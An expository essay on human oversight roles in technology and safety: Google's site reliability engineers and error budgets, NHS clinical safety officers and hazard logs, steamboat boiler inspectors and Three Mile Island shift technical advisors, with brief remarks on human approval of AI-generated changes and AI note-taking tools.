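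An error budget is not enough by itself, because a team that keeps running out of budget may choose to lower its reliability target. The budget also works only if SREs can stop launches, and at Google that depended on senior managers. A few disputes went as far as the chief executive. Sloss said management always backed the SREs, and people stopped trying to overrule them. Thurgood's policy sends disagreements to the chief technology officer. The pressure on an SRE usually comes from a product team, so the SRE can appeal to the chief executive. That option doesn't help a finance chief whose pressure comes from the chief executive.

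Even Google advises a freeze only as a drastic last resort. Google Cloud (2018) suggests that teams first agree to spend more time on reliability and less on new features.

The budget also assumes that a few failures are acceptable. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) concede that it suited simple web services better than it suits products that must never lose or expose people's data. When a search page fails to load, the user can try again. Trying again does not help once an address book has shown someone's private contacts to a stranger, so nobody would agree to allow a certain number of these errors each month.

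### From Google to HealthCare.gov

The team grew from seven engineers to more than 1,200 by 2014 and about 4,000 a decade later. In 2016 Google published a book about the job. Sloss had guessed that it might reach 3,000 copies, and later admitted that the guess was off by two orders of magnitude.

*Site Reliability Engineer*, an encyclopedia entry, lists Airbnb, IBM, LinkedIn and Netflix among the companies that adopted the role, and cites a 2021 DevOps Institute survey in which 22 per cent of organisations had adopted it. That figure may well be too high for companies in general, since the institute offers certificates in the subject and probably reached people who were already interested. Companies also adopted the title more readily than the rules. Sloss advised anyone applying for an SRE job elsewhere to ask how much code the team had written lately, because a team that had written only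 three functions in a month were operators with a new title.

A company that hires its first SRE also has to decide where the SRE will work. Google's *SRE Team Lifecycles* lists three options: in a product team, in an operations team, or as an adviser to several teams. An SRE in a product team could end up reporting to the people whose work they check, as the Pennsylvania Railroad's auditor did in 1852.

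The best-known use of Google's SREs outside the company was in the effort to fix HealthCare.gov, where people in states without their own insurance marketplace could buy health insurance. The US government launched the site on October 1, 2013. According to Data Center Knowledge, it crashed at launch and was still largely offline three weeks later. The government called in a small group of outsiders, including Mikey Dickerson, who had been an SRE at Google since 2006, according to USENIX's *Mikey Dickerson*.

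Dickerson found 55 contractors working on the site, but none of them had the job of keeping it online. They had no display to show whether it was working, so they found out by watching CNN. His group set up monitoring and held a daily meeting, later two a day, at which each team had to explain what had gone wrong. Pomona College Magazine's *Code Blue* (2014) describes one repair that cut an eight-second delay to two seconds by changing a few settings. More Google SREs joined later. The site was working tolerably by December 1, and more than eight million people had signed up by the following April.

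Little of this depended on error budgets. Dickerson called most of the work labour-intensive but not very hard, and HealthCare.gov was in such a bad state that almost any competent attention would have improved it. He said the contractors listened because his group were "the magical guys from the White House". The case is good evidence that somebody should be responsible for keeping a service running, but it does little to support Google's particular way of doing it.

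The SRE role also shows the limits of a job that no law requires. HealthCare.gov counts as a major failure because it led to an official inquiry by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG's *HealthCare.gov*). Google had employed SREs for ten years by then, but the people who built the site had not copied the role.

The repair did not make everyone willing to report mistakes either. InfoQ's *Too Big To Fail* (2015) recounts a talk by Nori Heikkinen, another Google SRE who worked on the site. In the last week of enrolment, the login system crashed because a contractor had run a huge database query to produce a report for his manager. He saw the trouble start but kept quiet for fear of losing his job. Google tells its SREs to investigate failures without blaming anyone, partly so that people in his position will speak up.

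### Developers who run what they build

Amazon rejected a separate team. Its technology chief, Werner Vogels, wrote in a 2006 comment (reproduced in *Werner Vogels*) that Amazon had no operations department: "you build it; you run it." Developers who have to get up at night when their software fails have a strong reason to make it reliable. They also hear directly from customers. In an interview that year, quoted in *ACM Queue*, Vogels said the arrangement had greatly improved the quality of Amazon's services.

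Making developers bear the consequences of their own mistakes is a serious alternative to an oversight job, where someone's main duty is to check them. This arrangement evidently did not stop Amazon from growing. According to Killalea, its storage service S3 had eight component services at its launch in 2006 and 262 by 2019.

Sloss agrees that separating developers from their service gives very bad results if done badly. But he argues that a good SRE team works almost as part of the development team and applies what it learns from one service to all the others. For example, if a Gmail release goes wrong, the SREs can build the fix into tools that Maps also uses. When developers run their own services, each team may have to find the same fix itself.

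Sloss also describes engineers who came to Google from a large, unnamed company that worked the other way. They arrived believing that "SRE is the devil". He says that within 18 months all of them had changed their minds and found that they needed only a third to a half as much development time for a similar result. But these engineers had chosen to work at Google, and Sloss founded the team he is praising. He doesn't compare similar services under both systems, which would be a fair test.

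The two systems are also more alike than their slogans suggest. Google hands badly built services back to their developers, and Sloss would like every developer to spend six months in an SRE team. The main difference is that someone outside the product team can stop a launch at Google, while Amazon leaves that decision to the developers.

### Software that acts, and people who never hear about it

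SREs have always tried to hand their work over to software. Sloss reported that by about 2024 Google was using machine learning to spot failures, including electrical faults in data centres, before ordinary alarms did. It also used AI to summarise incidents for engineers who joined late, which saved them several minutes of reading. AI could draft repairs too. Steve McGhee, who interviewed Sloss, said he would use such a draft as a head start but would not submit it directly, so a person would still approve the change.

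AI agents that write software put more pressure on this approval, especially where developers rely on passed tests, as some interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did. An error budget offers some protection, since a bad release counts against it whether a person or an agent wrote the code. But the budget shrinks only after users encounter errors, and agents that produce more releases can use it up sooner.

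An outage at Google in 2021 shows how approval can fail even when engineers have planned for it. The program involved, which was much simpler than an AI agent, compared the computing resources each service used with the amount reserved for it, and reduced the reservation if the service regularly used less. Falzone and Treynor Sloss explain that the program received a false figure for one critical service and calculated a reservation far below what the service needed.

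Google's engineers had foreseen that the program might make a mistake, so it waited several weeks before applying the cut to give someone time to step in. But nobody had set it up to notify anyone. When the wait ended, the cut took effect and the service failed.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss draw on control theory, which holds that anyone controlling a system needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a model of how it works and a way to observe its state. The engineers could have cancelled the cut at any time, but they could not see that it was coming. The program was also set to make the cut after the delay unless someone cancelled it. If it had required approval, the service would have kept its resources, but someone would have had to answer every harmless request too.

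## The clinical safety officer: oversight required by a standard

A clinical safety officer is a doctor, nurse or other registered clinician who judges whether a piece of health software is safe enough to use with patients. In England, national standards require both the makers of health software and the hospitals that use it to name a clinical safety officer, whereas no law made Google hire site reliability engineers. In many hospitals, though, the officer has less power to stop a release than an engineer at Google, and fits the job around other duties.

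### A programme that relied on instinct

In 2002 England's National Health Service (NHS) set up the National Programme for IT to give each patient a single electronic record that every hospital and general practitioner (GP) could use. The agency in charge, NHS Connecting for Health, also introduced systems for referring patients to hospital, sending prescriptions to pharmacies and moving records between GP practices.

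Software like this can harm patients indirectly, because clinicians act on what it shows them. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, list several cases. One supplier's GP software fed the wrong codes into QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke. The error lasted seven years and affected at least 260,000 people. A hospital record system made by Cerner sent clinicians' orders to places where nobody acted on them. Such a fault is harder to notice than a broken bed, and this one harmed patients at least 149 times.

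In 2004 the deputy chief medical officer had the National Patient Safety Agency, another NHS body, review the programme. The agency's risk adviser found that the programme had no formal risk assessment and no system for managing safety, and that it relied on clinicians to deal with dangers by instinct. The adviser concluded that other safety-critical industries would have been more methodical. *Lessons from NHS Connecting for Health* (Baker and Harrison, 2011) summarises these findings. Baker was the programme's clinical director for patient safety, and Harrison was a senior safety engineer there.

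The programme then appointed a national clinical safety officer, on loan from the agency. It also borrowed methods from those other industries. It took principles from IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, and began to require a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. According to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, the nuclear industry used safety cases first, and the railways, the armed forces and petrochemical companies followed. In 2006 the agency reviewed the programme again and found real progress but some gaps.

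In August 2009 the NHS issued two standards, one for suppliers of health software and one for the organisations that use it. *Clinical Safety Assurance*, a chapter of guidance for GPs from about that time, describes the aim as a safety regime on a par with those of aviation and nuclear power. According to Safehand, a blog on clinical safety, uptake was slow because following the standards took the skills of an experienced safety engineer. The NHS rewrote them in plainer language in 2012. In 2018, after several changes of name, they became DCB0129, for manufacturers, and DCB0160, for hospitals and other users.

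### From a hazard to a signature

Suppose a hospital is about to install a prescribing system. A doctor could order 5 milligrams of morphine and the nurse's screen could show 5 millilitres. The ward stocks a concentrated liquid with 20 milligrams in each millilitre, so the patient would get 100 milligrams, twenty times the intended dose. The 5 millilitres would fit in one small syringe, so the nurse might not notice the error.

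The clinical safety officer tries to find such faults before the system goes live. The process described by NHS England, which runs the health service, starts with "what if" questions about each function of the software. The officer usually asks these in a workshop that should include people who work where the hospital will use the system. In NHS England's *Insights from a national Clinical Safety Officer*, the interviewer contrasts this with an officer alone "in a broom cupboard", typing into a spreadsheet. A ward nurse would know which strength of morphine the ward stocks, which a software developer probably wouldn't know.

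Each danger goes into a hazard log, with its possible effect on patients, the measures that control it and the risk that remains. The officer scores the danger for likelihood and severity. Baker and Harrison's programme accepted any valid method of assessing risk, so scales can differ. A simple one runs from 1 to 5 for each score and multiplies them:

risk score = likelihood × severity

Suppose the hospital will not accept a score above 8. The log for the morphine screen might then develop like this:

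| Stage | Likelihood | Severity | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system as delivered | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| The supplier corrects the screen and blocks orders with a mismatched unit | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| A pharmacist also checks every morphine order | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The severity stays at 5 because an overdose that gets past both controls could still kill. Only the likelihood falls, and that rating is largely a judgement because nobody has used the system on this ward yet. A team in a hurry could lower the risk score from 10 to 5 just by being optimistic about how often the pharmacist will catch an error.

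The controls also differ in strength. Software that rejects the wrong unit still works when a tired nurse forgets what the user guide says. But *Clinical Safety Assurance* accepts that guidance to users may be the only practical control for some hazards, especially those that depend on how people behave.

The safety case then explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and gives the evidence, such as tests showing that the corrected screen displays milligrams. It has to show that the hospital has understood and dealt with the relevant risks, not just that the system meets technical specifications. The officer checks that the team followed a suitable process and signs the documents.

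A manufacturer can reuse its DCB0129 case for every customer, but each hospital has to write its own DCB0160 case for the same product. The repeated work is useful because hospitals differ. A hospital without a pharmacist at night, for example, could not count on the check that brought the score down to 5, and would have to add another control or delay the launch.

In the terms used for AI agents, the officer approves a whole system before use and reviews incidents afterwards, but does not watch individual prescriptions. The role consists entirely of checking, so it is clearly an oversight job, though the officer usually has plenty of other work.

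### If the officer refuses

The officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and training in clinical risk management. Liz Barfield, a retired national officer interviewed by NHS England, was an emergency nurse who came to the field by accident through an interest in electronic referrals. Oskrochi and colleagues put the usual training at 9 to 12 hours, much of it online, for a job that involves approving software that may handle every prescription in a hospital.

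Under the national programme, rules barred a system from going live until a central group of clinicians and engineers had reviewed its safety documents and issued a certificate. The group could refuse if it was not satisfied. By 2011 it had issued more than 250 certificates.

Today the hospital decides whether to launch a system. If it does so over its safety officer's objection, it departs from the standard, but no central body monitors whether hospitals comply. Barfield told her interviewer that unsafe work gets "held up until it's put right". But she worked in a national team, and a part-time officer facing a chief executive may find it much harder to hold up unsafe work.

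Official guidance is inconsistent about who is accountable for the result. Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer* explains that accountability lies with an organisation's top management and never with the officer personally. But the NHS service standard, which tells teams how to design digital services, describes the officer as "accountable for clinical safety". An officer could therefore be blamed for a system that managers launched anyway. The American law of 1933 at least gave controllers a way to escape liability. Flashman (2026), chief digital officer of the campaign group Patient Safety Learning, argues in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* that clinical safety officers have never had the time, authority or protection they need.

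Refusing to release software can also be unsafe. Barfield joined England's Covid testing programme in April 2020. Her team rated the possible harm from wrong results as catastrophic, because many people could have died. They released the service anyway because they judged that the country was in more danger without tests. An officer who considered only the harm software can do would have blocked it.

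### Three deaths and "no serious incidents"

In their 2011 talk, Baker and Harrison reported 755 safety incidents but cited "no serious incidents to date" as support for their approach. Both statements can be true if most of the incidents were dangers that someone spotted in time.

Most of them probably were. Magrabi, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical safety of England's national programme for IT*, later analysed all 850 events that the programme's safety team handled between September 2005 and November 2011. Of these, 68 per cent were potentially hazardous but did not affect anyone's care, 24 per cent disrupted care, and 4 per cent were near misses. But 22 events involved harm to patients, and three of those patients died.

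Harrison also co-wrote the later paper, but the deaths are hard to reconcile with the talk. All three deaths may have happened after the talk, but that seems unlikely because the two totals differ by only about 95 events. Perhaps the speakers did not blame the software. Magrabi and colleagues describe the harm only as "associated with" the events, and they found that problems involving human factors were about four times as likely to lead to harm as technical ones. When a nurse misreads a confusing screen, people can disagree about whether the software or the nurse was at fault.

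The paper concludes that health IT can lead to death, so it seems right to count the first of these deaths as the major failure. The national officer probably took up the post by September 2005, when the safety team's records begin. The lag from the first death to the appointment is therefore zero at most and possibly as low as minus seven years, which would mean the officer was appointed seven years before the death. The timing of the mandate is less certain, because the 2009 standards could have come four years after the first death or two years before it.

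The job therefore appears to have come first, and early in the technology's life. Even in 2011, only about 3,000 GP practices were actively using the system for transferring records. But nobody was logging events before there was a safety team, so a death in 2003 could easily have gone unrecorded, and such a death would change the result. GPs used computers long before the programme, and any deaths from that older software belong in a separate entry.

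The reason for creating the post is clearer than how long the post took to appear. Baker and Harrison attribute it to a review and do not mention an accident. But the reviewer was comparing the programme with other industries, some of which had created safety posts only after people died, so the NHS could learn from their accidents without waiting for one of its own.

### "Have regard to" and "must comply"

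The two standards have their legal basis in section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The Act originally required NHS bodies to "have regard to" such standards, which meant that a hospital had to take a standard seriously but could depart from it for a good reason.

Parliament has since strengthened the law twice, as NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains. A 2022 Act changed the duty to "must comply", but this took effect only on July 7, 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then allowed the duty to cover IT suppliers from February 5, 2026.

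Neither change has yet given DCB0129 and DCB0160 more force. NHS England says that health bodies must still have regard to the current versions, and that future versions will probably use the stronger powers. The health department's *Information standards for health and adult social care in England* (2024) describes plans for a new procedure for preparing and publishing standards. The NHS published the current versions in 2018, before that procedure existed, so the stronger duty will apparently apply only once they are revised.

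Few busy clinicians are likely to follow this distinction. NHS England itself says in *Review of digital clinical safety standards* that the 2012 Act requires compliance.

### What hospitals did with the standards

In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, asking how many digital systems they used and how many had safety cases. The replies covered 14,747 systems, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Of the systems reported in enough detail to tell, 17.3 per cent had both the manufacturer's case and the user's case, and 70.1 per cent had neither. In the median NHS trust (trusts run hospitals or similar services), 24.5 per cent of systems had both. The overall share is lower because trusts with many systems tended to do worse.

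These figures depend on what each trust counted as a health IT system. Some counted almost nothing, and the totals ranged from three to 1,115. Software without the documents may still be safe, and some of the documents that exist may be templates with the hospital's name filled in. But 13 organisations, including a trust with 50 systems, reported that every system had both cases, so the standards can be met.

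A council of clinical safety officers argued in 2024 that old systems that had run for years without trouble probably carried less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues disagree, pointing to the seven-year QRISK2 error and to a failure in the national breast screening system that affected 122,000 women and lasted nine years. Their argument is stronger, because years of use without trouble are good evidence against faults that people would notice, but people missed these faults. One organisation told the researchers that it reviews old systems only when it develops them further or after a serious incident, which defeats the purpose of having an officer to address risks before they cause harm.

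Staffing explains some of the gap. A follow-up study, summarised in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* in August 2026, found that trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time equivalent officers. The average trust in the first study used 107 systems, or roughly 80 for each full-time officer. Even this figure probably makes the trusts look better staffed than they were, since officers usually did the work alongside other duties. Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals (2025) answered that the task was "a small part of multiple peoples' roles". Eleven organisations gave it to a senior leader such as the chief nurse, who can stop a launch but has little time to review it.

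The requirement is now 17 years old, yet in many hospitals the clinical safety officer still does the work alongside other duties. As with the Securities Act, an organisation can comply by naming someone it already employs.

### The national review

Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, health and care organisations, clinical safety officers and other experts. All of them wanted clinical risk management to stay mandatory, and they knew of no other standard that could replace the two existing standards. Officers and safety experts have an obvious interest in keeping the standards, but manufacturers, who bear some of the cost, also wanted to keep them. The groups consistently found existing enforcement insufficient and asked for better tracking of compliance, clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the standards, and a closer link with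 inspections. They also said the standards leave out critical subjects, including AI governance.

A public consultation ran from June 29 to September 11, 2026. HTN's *National review opens to inform revision of digital clinical safety standards* reports that the consultation covered whether to adopt different standards and whether the existing ones should apply to medical devices. NHS England promised to publish a summary of the responses with its proposals. The government plans to abolish NHS England, so a different body may have to carry out the proposals.

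Flashman told the review that the standards are the right instrument but have become paperwork for satisfying buyers. The researchers who produced the compliance figures want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, to enforce the standards. Enforcement would restore some of the outside pressure that the national programme's certificates once provided. But it would not help much unless hospitals also gave their officers time to do the work, because otherwise inspectors would mostly find more template documents.

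### AI that takes the notes

Hospitals and GP practices are adopting AI tools, known as ambient scribes, that listen to a consultation and write the notes. They can save two or three minutes per patient, according to Pharmacy Business. In 2025 NHS England sent a letter about clinicians' responsibilities when they use these tools. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) argues that the letter exposed how many clinicians did not know their legal obligations.

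The first step in NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is to assign a clinical safety officer and identify the main risks. The hazards it lists include missing information, wrong information and late notes. The officer's team then writes a hazard log and a safety case, as it would for a prescribing system.

The method fits these tools less well. The morphine screen makes the same mistake every time, so one test can find it and another can confirm the repair. A scribe might record correctly that 200 patients have no allergy to penicillin and then drop the "no" for the next one. The officer can estimate how often this happens but cannot rule it out, so catching the error depends largely on the doctor reading the note before saving it. The guidance also warns that products built on generative AI may introduce new functions by accident or because a user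 asks for them. A hazard log written at installation covers only the functions known at the time, which is presumably why the guidance also calls for continued monitoring.

Officers have had limited outside help. In January 2026 NHS England published a registry of 19 suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. In *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England promised example hazard logs and safety cases during 2026 and 2027, but many clinicians were already using the tools by then. The medical devices regulator published guidance on the tools' legal status on July 29, 2026, and NHS England told hospitals about it the same day in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026).

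GP practices have the least capacity for this work. Surrey and Sussex LMCs, committees that represent local GPs, advise that a clinical safety officer must oversee each use of a scribe, but that it is unrealistic to expect every practice to appoint one. They suggest asking the regional NHS board to fund and train a GP to do the job for many practices, but add that many boards are not yet able to help.

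## Jobs ordered after disasters: boiler inspectors and nuclear shift advisors

England created the job of clinical safety officer after a review rather than an accident, but the United States created steamboat inspectors and nuclear shift advisors after disasters. Even after a disaster, someone has to investigate, conclude that another person was needed, persuade an authority to require the job and find people to fill it. The authority often revises the job later.

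| Step | Steamboat boilers | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Deadly explosions from 1816 | Reactor accident, March 28, 1979 |
| Inquiry | From 1817 | From May 1979 |
| Finding that someone was missing | 1832 | July 1979 |
| Order | Weak law in 1838, strong law in 1852 | Letter to plants, October 30, 1979 |
| People in post | A full inspection service after 1852 | By January 1, 1980 |
| Revision | 1871 | 1985 |

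### Why boilers burst at the dock

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* dates the first deadly boiler explosion to June 9, 1816, when the *Washington* blew up on a trial run in Ohio. Voulgaris writes in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard* that Philadelphia's city council investigated the problem the next year, but that no regulation followed.

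A typical boiler on the western rivers was an iron cylinder with two large pipes, called flues, running through the water. Hot gas from the fire passed through the flues, and the water around them kept the metal from overheating. The pump that refilled the boiler ran off the boat's main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fire burning at landings to save time, so the water level fell and the exposed metal grew hot and weak. Most explosions happened at or near docks for this reason, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994).

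Crews knew that low water was dangerous but not why. One popular theory was that the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people in 1830, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study the question. Its researchers even blew up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. But the institute published the report in its own journal and printed only 500 separate copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

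Congress considered a ban on high-pressure boilers in 1824 and federal inspections in 1832, but passed neither. An 1832 report to Congress proposed inspectors but expressed doubt that lawmakers should decide what kind of engine a boat used. A Harvard student paper, *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), lists the obstacles as opposition from boat owners, disagreement about what caused the explosions, and above all doubts about whether the Constitution allowed Congress to interfere.

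In the spring of 1838, explosions on three steamboats killed more than 300 people. The worst was on the *Moselle* near Cincinnati, where Voulgaris counts 136 deaths and Langlois and colleagues count 151. Steamboat explosions had also killed three congressmen and a senator since 1831. The Senate had already passed a bill that year, and the *Moselle* explosion led the House to act.

### An inspector paid by the owner

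In July 1838 Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* on steam vessels. Owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months and their hulls every year. When an owner applied for an inspection, a federal judge appointed someone with suitable skills and no stake in making steam engines. The owner paid the inspector five dollars.

The inspector then certified whether, in his opinion, the boiler was sound and fit for use. The law set no test or maximum pressure, so two honest inspectors could reach opposite conclusions about the same boiler. An inspector who failed a boiler also disappointed the person paying him. The law did better on liability. If a boiler burst, the courts would presume the owner or crew negligent unless they could prove otherwise.

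Boiler explosions continued to kill people. Voulgaris reports more than 700 deaths in steamboat disasters between 1847 and 1852. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* attributes a similar number to seven explosions in eight months before the new law. The longer period is more plausible, because the figures in Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852.

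### What the new inspectors tested

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress created a proper inspection service. Each of 25 customs districts got two inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers. Federal officials chose them, so the owners no longer had any part in the selection. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee them, each paid $1,500 a year.

The main test used cold water. The inspector filled the boiler and pumped in more water until the pressure was well above what the boiler would face in service. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split during the test but not explode. For high-pressure boilers the law fixed the margin:

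test pressure = 1.5 × permitted working pressure

A new boiler of the standard size, 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron, had to withstand a test at 165 pounds per square inch before its owner could run it at 110. An old boiler that could be trusted only to 120 pounds in the test was limited to 80 in service.

A boiler that passed could still run dry or build up too much steam, so the inspector also examined the equipment meant to prevent this. The pumps had to keep the water four inches above the flues even when the boat was stationary, and gauges had to show the water level and pressure. Soft metal plugs had to melt and release the steam if the boiler overheated. Engineers racing other boats sometimes tampered with the safety valve to build up more steam, so the inspector could put one valve out of the crew's reach.

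A boat could not legally carry passengers without the inspectors' certificate. If they refused one, they had to give their reasons in writing, and the owner could appeal to a supervising inspector. The owner could not apply to inspectors in another district until he had fixed the faults. The same inspectors examined and licensed engineers and pilots, and could revoke a licence for negligence. An NHS safety officer does not have these powers, and a hospital can launch a system over their objection.

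Recruiting inspectors was harder. In August 1853 Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* reported that other government officers had not given the inspectors proper instruments. A week later the magazine printed *The New Steamboat Law*, a letter in which an engineer complained that the supervising inspectors in two districts could not stop a steamer's engines "to save their lives". He may have had a grudge, since the law had just put engineers under the inspectors' authority.

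The service still seems to have helped. Yearly figures in Langlois and colleagues show that the average rate of explosions per person-mile on the western rivers was about 70 per cent lower in 1853–1857 than in 1848–1852. They conclude that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first, and that the 1838 law did not. But the improvement can't all be attributed to the inspectors, because travel had been getting safer since the 1820s and, just before 1852, many boats had adopted the "doctor", a separate pump that kept filling the boiler while the boat was docked.

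### Nine heads, then one

The nine supervising inspectors met every year to agree on rules, but nobody was in charge of them. A Treasury agent complained in 1855 that a body without a head is a monster, and so is "a body with nine heads". The law also did not cover freight boats and tugs.

The *Sultana* disaster also showed that an annual inspection can approve a boat but can't protect passengers from what the captain does with it afterwards. In April 1865 the boat was carrying more than 2,400 people on the Mississippi, although its legal capacity was 376. Most were Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps. The boiler had been damaged, and the man who repaired it at Vicksburg testified that the captain was in too much of a hurry to have the job done properly. It exploded near Memphis and killed as many as 1,800 people. The law did require inspectors to examine boats as they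 came and went, but that only helped if an inspector was at the right dock on the right day.

In 1871 Congress put a single inspector general in charge of the districts and extended the rules to all steam vessels except public ones. This solved the problem of leadership divided among nine district heads, but it did not guarantee careful inspections. In 1904 the *General Slocum* caught fire in New York a month after passing inspection, and more than 1,000 people died. President Theodore Roosevelt fired the inspectors involved.

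### Why an insurer paid to look

The steamboat laws did not cover factory boilers. Members of a discussion club in Hartford, Connecticut, thought that better standards and regular inspections could prevent most explosions, which many people regarded as acts of God. They planned to use insurance to encourage owners to accept inspection, according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2023). Their company, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now called HSB, dates its founding to June 30, 1866.

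Inspection made financial sense for an insurer because it had to pay for explosions. The steamboat inspector of 1838, by contrast, received his five-dollar fee whether or not the boiler later burst. In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers 1,000 boilers, and four explode each year at $10,000 each, so it pays out $40,000. Inspecting every boiler for $10 would cost $10,000, and preventing two of the explosions would save $20,000 in payouts.

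The insurer could also gain by paying for repairs. By 1869 the Hartford company had 2,500 boilers under its care. When one in Providence was slightly damaged, Hartford's inspector examined the torn metal at once and the company paid to repair it, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*.

But owners who did not want an inspector could go without insurance. In 1897 the Hartford company counted 365 boiler explosions in the United States.

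Massachusetts already had state boiler inspectors in December 1910, when a boiler exploded at an ice plant near Pittsfield and killed 17 people. The inspectors began investigating by the next day. US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA* includes a newspaper story about the plant's engineer, William Dunn, who was among the dead. He had reportedly told his son that he did not think the boiler was fit to run, and that he would give a good deal to have the day's work over. If the story is true, the person who best understood the danger ran the boiler anyway, which is a good argument for giving the decision to somebody whose wages don't depend on keeping the plant running.

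### What the operators at Three Mile Island misread

Early on March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, lost the supply of water that carried away its heat. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should have. The valve then stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape.

A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it was closed. A reading on another instrument made it seem that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling just when the reactor needed more. The core overheated and was badly damaged.

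In May the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, formed a task force of its own engineers and scientists. Its first report, the *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Status Report and Short-Term Recommendations* (1979), proposed 23 requirements in July. One was for an instrument to show directly whether such a valve was open.

The task force also found a problem with the division of work. The shift supervisor was supposed to keep an overview of the plant and direct the operators, but early in the accident he apparently became absorbed in one section of the control panel, and he later left the control room to deal with a problem elsewhere. Supervisors got little practice at command on ordinary days because they spent part of their time on things like overtime schedules and meal money. Plants already had staff to protect workers from radiation, but nobody in the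 control room had the sole task of working out what the reactor was doing.

### An engineer with no controls to operate

The task force considered four remedies: more engineering training for operators, better computers and displays, an engineer on call, and an engineer on every shift. The first two would take too long. An engineer on call might arrive too late, because advice would be most valuable in the first minutes of an emergency. The task force therefore proposed putting an engineer on every shift, in a new post called the shift technical advisor.

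The advisor needed a bachelor's degree "or equivalent" in science or engineering, and training in how that particular plant would behave in an accident. The advisor did not need an operator's licence and was not allowed to operate the controls or give orders. In an emergency, the advisor would help the supervisor work out what was wrong and what to do. On quiet days the work was mostly review, such as studying equipment failures and operators' errors at the plant and reading reports from similar plants.

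At Three Mile Island, an advisor might have asked why pressure was falling if the valve was shut, a question that someone busy with the controls can easily miss. But the supervisor would have been free to ignore it, because the rules gave advisors no way to insist. Unlike a boiler inspector, an advisor could not stop anything, and reported to the person whose judgement was in question. The supervisor could also send the advisor out of the control room to work in the plant's technical support centre. It is unclear how often supervisors listened to their advisors.

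According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing document, the commission sent its letter about the requirements to all operating plants on October 30. Every plant had to have an advisor on duty by January 1, 1980. The task force expected most advisors to come from the power companies' own engineering departments, which made the two-month deadline possible. It also hoped that engineers who took turns on shift would get to know the operators better.

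### Combining the adviser with the person advised

The commission treated the separate advisor as a temporary measure until operators and control rooms improved. Its task force had been less sure that such improvements could replace the advisor. It favoured better training and displays in the long run, but wrote that they would not provide a "dedicated safety monitor".

In 1983 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the commission's outside experts, supported a plan to give the advisor's work to a senior operator, though it noted that the plan moved away from having an advisor independent of the operators. In August 1984 the committee changed its mind and objected in its *ACRS Comments on the Final Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1984). In its reply, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1984) summarized the committee's concern as the loss of the advisor's independent,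 "diverse" perspective.

In October 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission went ahead and gave plants a choice, according to its *Issue 134*. A plant could keep a separate shift advisor, or combine the post with that of a senior operator who had a suitable degree or a professional engineer's licence. The commission told plants that it preferred the combined post.

Combining the advisor's post with a senior operator's keeps engineering knowledge in the control room, but the operator who misreads a light is then also the engineer who is supposed to notice the mistake. The combined post is not an oversight job, because a senior operator's main duty is to run the reactor. However, a senior operator can act on a correct diagnosis, while a separate advisor first had to convince someone else. If supervisors often ignored their advisors, combining the posts may have been an improvement.

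In January 1986 the commission went further and told its staff to draft a rule requiring a degree in engineering or physical science for everyone who applied to become a senior operator after January 1, 1991. The rule would have exempted people who already held the licence, but new applicants could no longer have substituted the "equivalent" of a degree. The commission withdrew the proposal in August 1989 and instead issued a policy statement on operators' education, which imposed no new requirement.

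### Why one took decades and the other nine months

Death tolls do not explain the difference. Steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848, according to one estimate that Langlois and colleagues cite, while the accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time.

It was much easier to agree about Three Mile Island than about steamboat explosions. Three Mile Island was a single accident with undeniable damage, and investigators could reconstruct what had happened within weeks. The steamboat explosions were separate disasters over a long period, so owners could blame a drunken engineer for one and a reckless captain for the next. People went on arguing about the physics even after the Franklin Institute's experiments. Some people still disagreed about what mattered most at Three Mile Island, but the task force deliberately chose measures that later inquiries were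 unlikely to contradict.

The commission also regulated few organisations. The United States had roughly 70 working reactors, all run by companies that employed engineers and already answered to the commission. Steamboats, by contrast, had hundreds of owners. In 1840 about half the boats belonged to groups of two to four people, and nearly a third to groups of five or more.

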